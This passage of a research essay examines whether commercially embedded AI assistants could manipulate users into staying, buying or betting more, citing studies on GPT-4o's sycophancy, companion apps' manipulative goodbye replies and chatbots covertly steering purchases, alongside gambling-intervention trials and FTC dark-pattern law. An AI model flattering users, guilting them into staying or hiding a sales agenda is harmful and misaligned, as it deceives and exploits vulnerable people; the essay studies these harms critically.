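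Users complained immediately. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later added sycophancy tests and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Under that rule, the tone team's doubts could have blocked HH's launch.

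There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people. Employees noticed the flattery and said so, but a bookmaker might not have a team to judge its assistant's tone.

### Do customers punish a pushy assistant?

Some people think customers are protected enough because a company that manipulates them may lose them. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents a version of this argument. The company says its goal "isn't to hold your attention", and that it watches whether people return as a sign that the product is useful.

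Some of the evidence supports this. Chai's reward model for continuing the conversation produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, and the company did better when it also accounted for users' satisfaction with the replies. The twelfth version of Meta's model was over-trained and lost engagement. OpenAI withdrew HH within days because people noticed the flattery and hated it.

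The argument works best when customers can see what the assistant is doing, can leave easily, and bring in more money the longer they stay. A companion app with a flat monthly fee meets the last condition, because an assistant that annoys subscribers into leaving brings in no extra money before they go. The company could still gain by making it harder to leave.

A bookmaker's revenue from a customer is his monthly loss multiplied by the number of months he stays. Suppose that with a restrained assistant, a man loses £20 a month for five years, or £1,200. With a pushy one, he loses £200 a month and runs out of money after ten months, having lost £2,000. The bookmaker keeps him for a sixth of the time but earns more, and the pushy assistant would be more profitable as long as he lasted more than six months. Meta's A/B tests each ran for seven days, and in a test that short the bookmaker would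 see only that the customer was betting ten times as much.

Repeat use is also a poor sign of satisfaction when the product can become compulsive. A gambler who comes back every night to win back losses counts as retained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the ones who used ChatGPT most. Unhappy people may have used it more, but either way a company that counts daily return visits would have scored them as its most successful users.

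Reputation also corrects only the problems that enough people notice. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored a version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was also too sycophantic, but it drew less protest and remained the default. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases don't prove that flattery caused the crises, and they involve so few of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users that such harm would hardly change an average retention figure.

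In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and was judged safer by outside experts. Some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The company also aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

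## Can a chatbot keep people from leaving?

Most of the evidence comes from companion apps, whose makers earn more from subscriptions, add-ons or advertising when users stay. Experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot can delay someone's exit by a minute or so, but it is much less clear that one can keep people coming back for months. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run.

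### Goodbyes and how apps answer them

An app needs a sign that the user is leaving before it can time an appeal to that moment, and some users give one by saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched real conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness app. The rate was 11.8% in data from an earlier experiment. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations and appeared in over half of the longest ones, although longer conversations also have more text in which a match can occur. A betting app wouldn't need a goodbye, since a customer who taps "log out" or withdraws their balance gives much the same signal.

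The researchers then checked how six popular companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each app. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers sorted the replies that pressed the user to stay into six tactics:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies)
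- implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot (21%)
- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something the user would miss, such as a selfie (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%)

PolyBuzz used at least one manipulative tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, never used any. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) repeats the headline figure of 37%, which excludes Flourish. The other five apps sent 1,000 replies, of which 374 were manipulative. With Flourish included, the rate is 31% of 1,200 replies.

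The audit shows that such replies are common in these apps, but it can't show where they come from. A company may have asked for them in a system prompt, or a model may have learned them in training. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and a possessive one may describe grabbing the user's arm because its creator wrote it that way. Chai had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps, even though its engineers had published a method for training chatbots to keep conversations going, so training for engagement doesn't necessarily produce this behaviour.

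### "One more thing"

To test whether the appeals work, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults $3 each to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Participants then saw a pop-up saying that their required time was over, and had to pick one of three goodbyes. Jessie answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. Participants could then press a button to end the conversation or continue for up to ten more minutes.

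| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further words | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

All five appeals kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The largest reported increase in messages was 14-fold, though the reported averages give a figure closer to 16. Either ratio is large mainly because almost everyone in the control group left at once. In absolute terms, the curiosity hook added about three messages and 82 seconds. The messages were about five words each, and many were probably some version of "Sure what is it?"

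The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had sent at least one more message, 50 for each appeal. In 75.4% of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely. One participant whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another answered the plea not to leave with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The two weakest appeals drew only about one further message on average, so much of their effect may have been people saying goodbye a second time.

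To examine why people stayed, the researchers used mediation analysis, which tests whether a message raised a certain feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity linked the hook to extra time, messages and words. Anger linked all five appeals to extra messages and words but not to extra time, as one would expect if people sent a quick objection and left. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

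Participants rated these feelings only after they had finished chatting, so some who stayed may have concluded that they were curious because they had stayed. The result for enjoyment is firmer. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale after a 15-minute chat, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. People stayed longer without expecting to enjoy the chat more. This resembles the gap between wanting and liking that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction, although a moment's curiosity is very different from a craving that lasts for years.

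The follow-up also varied how long people chatted before saying goodbye. The hook worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on much of a relationship. A bookmaker's assistant could probably use it on a new customer.

The setting could have biased these results in either direction. People who do online tasks for money usually want to finish and start the next one, but they may also have taken Jessie's reply as part of the job. None of them had decided to leave, since a pop-up told them to say goodbye. Someone who closes an app because dinner is ready might ignore the same message. The experiments measured minutes, so they can't show whether people would have come back the next day or stayed away because the reply put them off.

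### Which appeals put people off

To see whether the appeals would drive customers away, De Freitas and colleagues had another 1,137 people read a user's goodbye and an imaginary companion app's reply, then rate how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after one in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm and 70 after one in which it pleaded with the user not to leave. The last two replies also made people more likely to say they would warn others and that the company deserved to be sued.

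The curiosity hook drew no such backlash. Participants recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it made no significant difference to their intention to quit, which averaged 43, or to any of the other measures. The most effective appeal in the chat experiment was therefore also among the least damaging to the company. A company that compared all five appeals in live tests would probably drop the arm-grabbing and keep the curiosity hook. Customers' annoyance may protect them from crude pressure but do little to protect them from subtler pressure.

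These participants were judging one message from an app that didn't exist. The hook could weaken by the tenth evening, especially if the "one more thing" is never worth hearing. In a talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas (2026) reported that curiosity is less effective at keeping people in a chat when they perceive an intent to manipulate. On Reddit, some participants in the chat experiment called the chatbot, Jessie, "clingy" and "whiny".

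### Why people come back

A hook can only delay an exit, but people also return to companions, partly because talking to one makes them feel better. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), another study led by De Freitas, found that people who chatted with a companion every day for a week were less lonely after the sessions than before, though the effect was small (0.20 standard deviations). They were also significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. Loneliness fell over the week in the control group too, so the companion can't account for all of the improvement.

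The relief doesn't seem to last. In a review of the research, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) says that it returned with each session but did not build up. A companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, and better than watching YouTube videos. But in another experiment he discusses, texting a randomly assigned person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The pairs had met briefly in person, which may have helped. For a few users, the benefit may be much larger. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide.

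If a companion chatbot relieves loneliness only until the next evening, people have a good reason to open the app again, and nightly use isn't necessarily compulsive. But such short-lived relief suggests that lonely people could become the companion's most regular users. If the companion is part of a betting app, they also see the bets each time they visit.

### Losing a companion

Attachment could make a chatbot hard to give up even if it never appeals to users as they try to leave. The best-known evidence comes from Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt began answering "let's change the subject".

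De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 in total, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

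Some of this was ordinary consumer anger. The company had removed a feature people had paid for, and 321 posts after the change mentioned refunds, about five times as many as mentioned mental health. People who post about Replika on Reddit are also likely to be unusually devoted to it. But disappointment doesn't explain the whole reaction. In a survey, 120 users expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing their Replika, but they expected to mourn the Replika more. Of the things they rated, a pet was the only one they expected to mourn more than their Replika.

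In a later experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. They rated their mourning at 8 out of 100 if the update left the companion unchanged, 51 if it made the companion cold, and 39 if it made the companion cold but they could go back to the old version. ChatGPT users who felt they had lost a friend when GPT-5 came out reacted similarly. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes 1,482 posts from the protest against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI then made the model available again.

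A bookmaker could benefit from this kind of attachment without planning to. Customers who grew fond of its assistant would lose it if they closed their betting accounts. The bookmaker could let them keep using the assistant after they left, but would earn nothing from doing so.

The attachment may also make some appeals more effective. In his review, De Freitas argues that companions keep people by comforting them and by seeming to need care themselves. He predicts that a companion's show of distress will work better on users who are already attached to it. Guilt had no detectable effect after 15 minutes with Jessie. It might affect someone who has talked to a companion every night for more than a year, but nobody has tested this yet.

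### Does dependence grow over weeks?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, wanting outlasted liking, at least if sadness at the end of conversations is a measure of wanting. This sadness rose by an average of about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale across all versions of the chatbot. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Participants also felt less understood over the four weeks.

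The researchers measured behavior as well as ratings. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a parallel study who had talked to the AI only once, a month earlier. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness. Four weeks with a relationship-seeking version of the AI also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points out of 100. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

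This attachment brought no measurable benefit. After four weeks, people who used the relationship-seeking version had almost the same emotional health as those who used the relationship-avoiding version, and the small difference in social health was not significant. People assigned to talk about emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to talk about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. For every 11 people who talked about emotional topics with a relationship-seeking version, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less, about twice the effect of the relationship-seeking version alone.

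The month-long study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which the heaviest users of ChatGPT fared worst, was also a randomised trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Participants averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, compared with 4.4 with text. Some of the difference may arise because listening takes longer than reading, but the trial is evidence that a design choice can increase the time people spend with a chatbot.

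The effects on dependence are much less certain. The first version of the paper reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text. But that analysis held daily use constant, and because the voices had increased daily use, doing so can create misleading differences between the groups. A revised version reports no significant effects from any assigned condition.

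Heavier users were only slightly lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than the rest, whether heavy use was the cause or the result. Dependence also averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The trial had no group without a chatbot. Most participants used theirs for about five minutes a day, little more than the researchers had asked, so the trial is a weak test of what happens to someone who talks to a companion for hours.

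In another trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or social health. According to the review by De Freitas, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot four weeks after the trial.

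### Staying for a year, stopping for a fortnight

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI for about a year. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 answered the second, and a quarter of those had stopped using the app. The share may well be higher among people who didn't answer. People were more likely to continue if they had made chatbots a bigger part of their daily lives at the start, but not if they used them mainly for companionship. This counts somewhat against the idea that an emotional bond keeps people subscribed.

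People who kept up intensive chatbot use also had slightly lower wellbeing a year later and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers adjusted for earlier wellbeing, but the study is observational, and a bad year could lead someone both to socialize less and to use a chatbot more.

One trial avoids this problem by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users from more than thirty AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. The two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help instead. The result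 therefore doesn't directly contradict the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, but it suggests that even practical use can displace human company.

The two-week group's emotional state did not change significantly, so there was no sign of anything like withdrawal. However, the researchers had accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Anyone who couldn't bear to stop would probably have declined, and a study of compulsive use would need those people most.

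### From more conversation to more consumption

The chatbots in all these studies offered only conversation. People spent the 82 seconds gained by the curiosity hook on more chat, which by itself earns a bookmaker nothing. A slot player who spent the same 82 seconds playing at 600 spins an hour, with a £1 stake and a 10% house edge, would lose an average of £1.37. Whether an assistant could turn extra chat into extra play probably depends on what the "one more thing" is. A free spin would take the player straight back to the game, while an anecdote about the assistant's day might take up time that could have been spent playing.

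We also can't learn much from the experiments about customers who have a strong reason to leave. The man who is £60 down and types that he ought to stop has made his own decision, whereas Jessie's partners were following a pop-up. His decision might make him harder to keep, or a single hint about the match in Spain might be enough to undo it. No one has yet run that experiment with people who are trying to stop betting or vaping.

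## Does talking to an agent change how much people buy, smoke or bet?

Chatbots can change which product people choose, and they probably help some smokers quit. But nobody appears to have published a study of whether a seller's own agent makes customers vape or bet more. The closest evidence comes from experiments that used chatbots to sell things, and from trials that used chatbots, messages or phone calls to reduce smoking or gambling.

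### Steering shoppers

In the most realistic shopping experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Without telling participants, the researchers designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which either listed the sponsored books first with neutral descriptions or tried to sell them.

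| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, so talking to a chatbot made little difference unless the model had instructions to sell. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot without labels said they noticed any bias.

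With the labels, the share of participants who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The standard errors are consistent with a true drop of about 12 points, so labels may do some good, but even then nearly half of the participants would have chosen a sponsored book. People may also be swayed by a sales pitch they notice. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 assistant steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. They estimate that about 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had steered them the other way. The steering had a smaller but still significant effect on the roughly 61% of participants who noticed it.

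The persuasive chatbots in the e-book experiment often talked down the alternatives. Adding caveats about the other books had the strongest association with a sponsored choice (20.9 points), followed by describing them flatly (18.9 points) and tailoring the pitch to the reader (11.8 points). The models chose these techniques during each conversation, so the tailoring may not have caused the choice, since readers who were already receptive may have prompted more of it. An assistant in a betting app could describe the alternatives to betting, such as going to bed, just as unenthusiastically.

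Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would increase sales, but the experiment didn't show this. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. If a bookmaker's assistant changed only which bet customers chose, as the chatbots did with books, it could still be profitable if it moved them to parlays, which have a higher house edge.

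### Getting people to spend more

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing overspending. Some of its 233 participants imagined buying products such as a fitness tracker on a fixed budget. They rated four options for each purchase before and after a conversation with a GPT-4o agent. One option suited the buyer. The other three were a product that might not exist, one that cost more than the budget, and one with a low initial price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget.

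Participants switched to a harmful choice in 61.4% of cases when the agent had a hidden goal of promoting a bad option, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, which is still a large gap. But each group had only about 40 people, and no one spent any money. The figures also combine all three kinds of bad choice, so they don't show how often people agreed to exceed the budget.

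Google DeepMind ran a much larger set of experiments, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), participants either talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that favoured one side. The comparison therefore shows what conversation adds to one-sided information.

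In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then received a small bonus, £1 in Britain, which they could keep or invest in their chosen strategy. The investment could double, keep its value or halve. People who had talked to the model were significantly more likely to invest than those who had read the cards. Of all the choices in these experiments, this was the most like a bet, although British participants made it only once and could lose no more than 50p.

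The model did worse with a product that people use repeatedly. In the health experiments, participants compared two fictitious food supplements and could give up part of their bonus for a trial lasting several days. Talking to the model did not significantly change how many paid for the trial. Participants found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on finance, perhaps partly because of its safety training. The cards in this experiment, which contained supposed customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive. The result is a good reason not to assume that success with investments carries over to nicotine, though it doesn't show that chatbots can't sell supplements.

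Akbulut and colleagues did not test disclosure labels. In the finance experiments, participants rated the model about 3.5 out of 5 for being balanced and objective even though it was arguing for one side, which means many of them can't have found it very biased.

Emotional pressure added little where researchers measured it. Giving Sabour and colleagues' agent a list of established manipulation tactics made no significant difference to how often people switched to a bad choice. In DeepMind's experiments on public policy, the model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal, but the extra cues did not make it significantly more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, while sowing doubt and disparaging other people were associated with more. These are correlations, and the model may have appealed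 to fear and guilt more often when participants resisted. But in the experiments on goodbyes, Jessie's plea not to leave was also one of the weakest appeals. An assistant with a sales target may therefore be effective without instructions to use psychological tactics.

### Chatbots that help smokers quit

Trials of chatbots designed to help people quit test whether conversation can reduce consumption. One of the largest experiments, *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement*, covered 57,214 users of the Smoke Free app, some of whom also had access to a supportive chatbot. After a month, 15.8% of users with the chatbot reported that they were not smoking, compared with 7.1% of those without it.

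The analysis counts everyone who didn't answer the follow-up survey as a smoker. The published figures imply that about 20% of the chatbot group answered, compared with about 10% of the others. Among those who answered, 79.5% of the chatbot group and 73.3% of the others had quit. The apparent doubling in the quit rate may therefore mean that the chatbot helped many more people quit, or mostly that it made them more likely to answer the survey.

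Pooled results from several trials are positive but more modest. *Effectiveness and Acceptability of Conversational Agents for Smoking Cessation* found that conversational agents raised the odds of quitting by 66%, although the quality of the studies was mixed. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites an analysis of five randomised trials in which people with a conversational agent were 29% more likely to be abstinent at six months. If 10 in 100 smokers would have quit without one, about 13 would quit with one. The five trials had 58,796 participants in total, so the Smoke Free experiment may well be included and account for most of them.

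Smokers' own reports may also exaggerate success. *Effectiveness of a Conversational Chatbot (Dejal@bot) for the Adult Population* describes its primary care trial as the first published one to check long-term abstinence among users of a quit-smoking chatbot with biochemical tests.

Most of this evidence concerns older chatbots. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) gave 23 smokers a chatbot built on a large language model, but tested only whether it was practical and whether people liked it. There is even less evidence on vaping. The review *Vaping cessation interventions* found 11 randomised trials with 8,182 participants. Seven tested nicotine replacement or other drugs and four tested behavioural therapies, and the review has no separate category for chatbots.

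### Gabi and the gamblers

Gabi is a chatbot for people whose gambling may be becoming a problem. Flinders University and South Australia's Statewide Gambling Therapy Service developed it with an American company. *Gabi* (Weragoda, 2026), a final report on the project, describes a trial in which 31 people, 29 of them men, could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked for 28 days. Therapists read the conversations each weekday morning and contacted two participants who had expressed distress. Two participants sought a referral to the therapy service, and one completed a course of therapy.

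Some participants tested Gabi by asking how to get more out of their bets. One invented a scenario with colours and numbers, then asked which colour and square to bet on. Gabi complimented the participant's imagination but declined to choose. A participant who went on to therapy said they were "definitely gambling less", but the trial had no control group and wasn't designed to measure whether gambling fell. The team plans a pilot trial in which 66 people seeking treatment will get standard therapy with or without Gabi.

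### Why 65% is less impressive than it sounds

A much larger study appears to show that automated messages work very well. In *The use of personalized messages on wagering behavior of Swedish online gamblers*, Auer and Griffiths (2020) studied 7,134 customers of five gambling sites. Software on the sites looked for signs of risky play, such as heavy losses or rising deposits, and showed customers a message at their next login. A typical message said that the customer seemed to be depositing more lately and suggested setting a limit. In 65% of cases, customers staked less on the day they read a message than their daily average over the previous week. In 60% of cases, they staked less in the week after the message than in the week before it.

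The study had no control group. Instead, Auer and Griffiths compared their results with an even split, assuming that half of customers would bet less and half would bet more if the messages did nothing. But the software picked people whose gambling had recently been unusual for them, and unusual weeks tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose a man stakes €200, €500 or €800 each week at random, and the software messages him only after an €800 week. He will stake less the next week two times out of three, even if he never reads the message.

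The one-day figure also compares a single day with a weekly average, which will produce many apparent reductions. Many people bet small amounts on most days and a lot on a few. Someone who stakes €10 on six days and €640 on the seventh averages €100 a day, so six of the seven days are below average.

Customers who had just won more than €10,000 also bet less, in 70% of cases on the day and 74% over the next week. The messages may have persuaded them to enjoy their winnings, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern after an extreme week. High-risk customers were the least likely to cut back. Auer also works for neccton, the company that makes the messaging software, so an independent trial would be particularly useful.

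### What a control group reveals

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, ran a randomised trial with customers whose losses over the past year were in the top 0.5% (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020, *Reaching Out to Big Losers*). The researchers put 3,009 of these customers into groups of three, matched by age, sex and losses. In each group, one person got a phone call, one got a letter and one got nothing.

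The callers told customers that they were among the company's biggest losers, asked them to guess how much they had lost and offered to tell them the actual amount. They then encouraged customers to think about their gambling and told them about limits and breaks. The calls lasted six minutes on average.

The researchers measured theoretical loss, the amount staked multiplied by the house edge, because it shows how much someone is betting without the effect of luck. Over 12 months, it fell by 30% in the phone group, 13% in the letter group and 7% in the group that nobody contacted. Since betting fell by 7% even without contact, a better estimate of the effect is about 23 percentage points for the phone call and 6 for the letter.

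These figures come from the 596 groups in which the first person took the call and the second received the letter. People who answer a call from a gambling company may be more willing to change than others, and the matching can't correct for that, so 23 points may be too high. But the effect lasted. According to *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, the phone group's theoretical loss had fallen by 29% after 12 weeks, compared with 3% for people who weren't contacted.

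This is the best evidence that a conversation can change how much people bet. The company based the calls on betting records it already had, and an embedded agent could use them in the same way. Customers might not take the facts as seriously from a chatbot.

One-way messages have done worse in other large tests. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Do Behaviorally Informed Pop-up Messages Curb Problematic Gambling Behavior?* (2023) describes two field experiments on gambling sites in which no message significantly reduced spending. Auer and Griffiths also found small effects in their earlier research on slot players who had played 1,000 games in a row. A simple pop-up got 0.67% of sessions to end, and an improved one got 1.39%. They suggest that a message at login may work better because the player isn't yet absorbed in the game. If so, a protective assistant should speak to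 players before they start betting.

### One choice or hundreds

The shopping experiments show larger effects than the quitting trials, but that doesn't mean it is easier to increase consumption than to reduce it, because quitting smoking is much harder than picking a different novel. People in quitting trials also usually want to quit, so the chatbot helps them do something they have already chosen. A selling agent that talked to someone trying to stop would be working against that choice, though the person's cravings might make the sale easier.

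One-off experiments can also miss effects that build up through repetition. Suppose a slot player has a 95% chance of continuing after each spin. The average session is 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20 spins. If an assistant raises that chance to 96%, the average session becomes 25 spins. A difference of one percentage point, far too small for the e-book experiment to detect, would lengthen the average session by a quarter. Repetition could also weaken the effect, because customers may learn to ignore an assistant that always encourages them to bet.

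### The missing trial

None of the published studies fully tests an embedded agent. In the e-book experiment, the chatbot was selling a product that isn't addictive. The Smoke Free experiment involved nicotine, but its chatbot was designed to help people quit. The Norwegian trial measured betting after the seller contacted its customers, but the callers were human and were trying to get them to bet less.

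A direct trial would randomly divide a bookmaker's new customers into three groups. One would use the app without an assistant, one would have an assistant that only answered questions, and one would have an assistant that also tried to sell bets. Over at least six months, researchers would record stakes, deposits and theoretical loss. They would also ask customers about betting elsewhere and, to detect compulsive use, about failed attempts to stop. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of having an assistant that answers questions, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the selling.

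The trial would have to be very large because losses vary so much between customers. If the standard deviation of losses is five times the average, an 80% chance of detecting a 5% increase requires about 157,000 customers in each group (*2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (5/0.05)²*). Adjusting for each customer's earlier betting would reduce that number, but new customers have no such record. Only a large operator could run such a trial. A vaping version could count puffs on the device and test saliva for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, to detect people who were also vaping on another device.

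Giving one group the selling assistant makes the trial unethical, at least if researchers expect serious losses. Akbulut and colleagues say that deliberately causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, citing the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of principles for research on people. Researchers could exclude anyone with a gambling problem, much as Sabour and colleagues excluded people with mental health conditions, but they would then learn little about the customers most likely to be harmed.

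A safer trial would start with a selling assistant already in use and turn off the selling for a random group of customers. Nobody would face more pressure than before, and any fall in betting would show how much the selling had added. The trial might underestimate the harm, because someone who had already developed a compulsion could keep betting after the selling stopped. Laboratory experiments could test single messages on people without gambling problems, using the researchers' money and a cap on losses, but they would again be short and low-stakes.

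If a company introduced an assistant in some countries before others, researchers could compare betting before and after each launch. They would need to allow for football seasons and anything else that changed at the same time. A bookmaker that has A/B-tested its assistant may already know much about how it affects its own customers' betting, at least over the length of the test. A regulator could ask for those results, with separate figures for customers who were chasing losses when the test began.

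## What have dark-pattern cases established, and would they reach a conversation?

A company's internal test results may give a regulator damning evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtained years of internal tests and emails from Amazon in a case about its Prime subscription. The case ended in September 2025 with a $2.5 billion settlement. But it concerned screens and buttons, and the same laws would be harder to apply to an assistant that writes a new reply every time.

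### Deception, unfairness and ROSCA

The FTC relied on two laws against Amazon. The first, the FTC Act, bans unfair or deceptive practices in almost any kind of business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. If a company aims a practice at a particular group, such as people who are ill, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

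A practice can be unfair even if it misleads nobody. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to customers or competition. Small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury, but distress alone usually isn't enough.

The second law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), covers negative-option subscriptions sold online, which renew and charge until the customer cancels. JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B* (2025) says sellers must clearly disclose all material terms beforehand, get the customer's informed consent, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The law doesn't define "simple". It doesn't cover a bet or a single pack of vape cartridges, because neither renews automatically.

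### How Amazon sold Prime and made it hard to leave

Amazon Prime cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year, and subscriptions brought in $25 billion a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes how people subscribed by accident. On the way to checkout, shoppers reached a page they couldn't skip. In 2018, it had a large orange button marked "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing the button started a free trial that turned into a paid subscription after 30 days, even if the shopper then abandoned the purchase. To refuse, shoppers had to click a small blue link that read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping." The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom.

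Signing up took one or two clicks. Cancelling on a computer took at least six, through a process that Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. It worked like this from 2016 until about April 2023:

1. The customer found the Prime page, for instance by choosing the eleventh link in the third column of a menu.
2. They opened "Manage Membership" and pressed "End Membership", which didn't end the membership but led to the first Iliad page.
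3. That page reminded them of the benefits they had used and invited them to start shopping or watching videos. They had to press "Continue to Cancel", the middle of three buttons.
4. The second page offered other prices, such as a switch to annual payment, and had the same three choices.
5. The third page had five options. Only the last, "End Now", cancelled the membership immediately.

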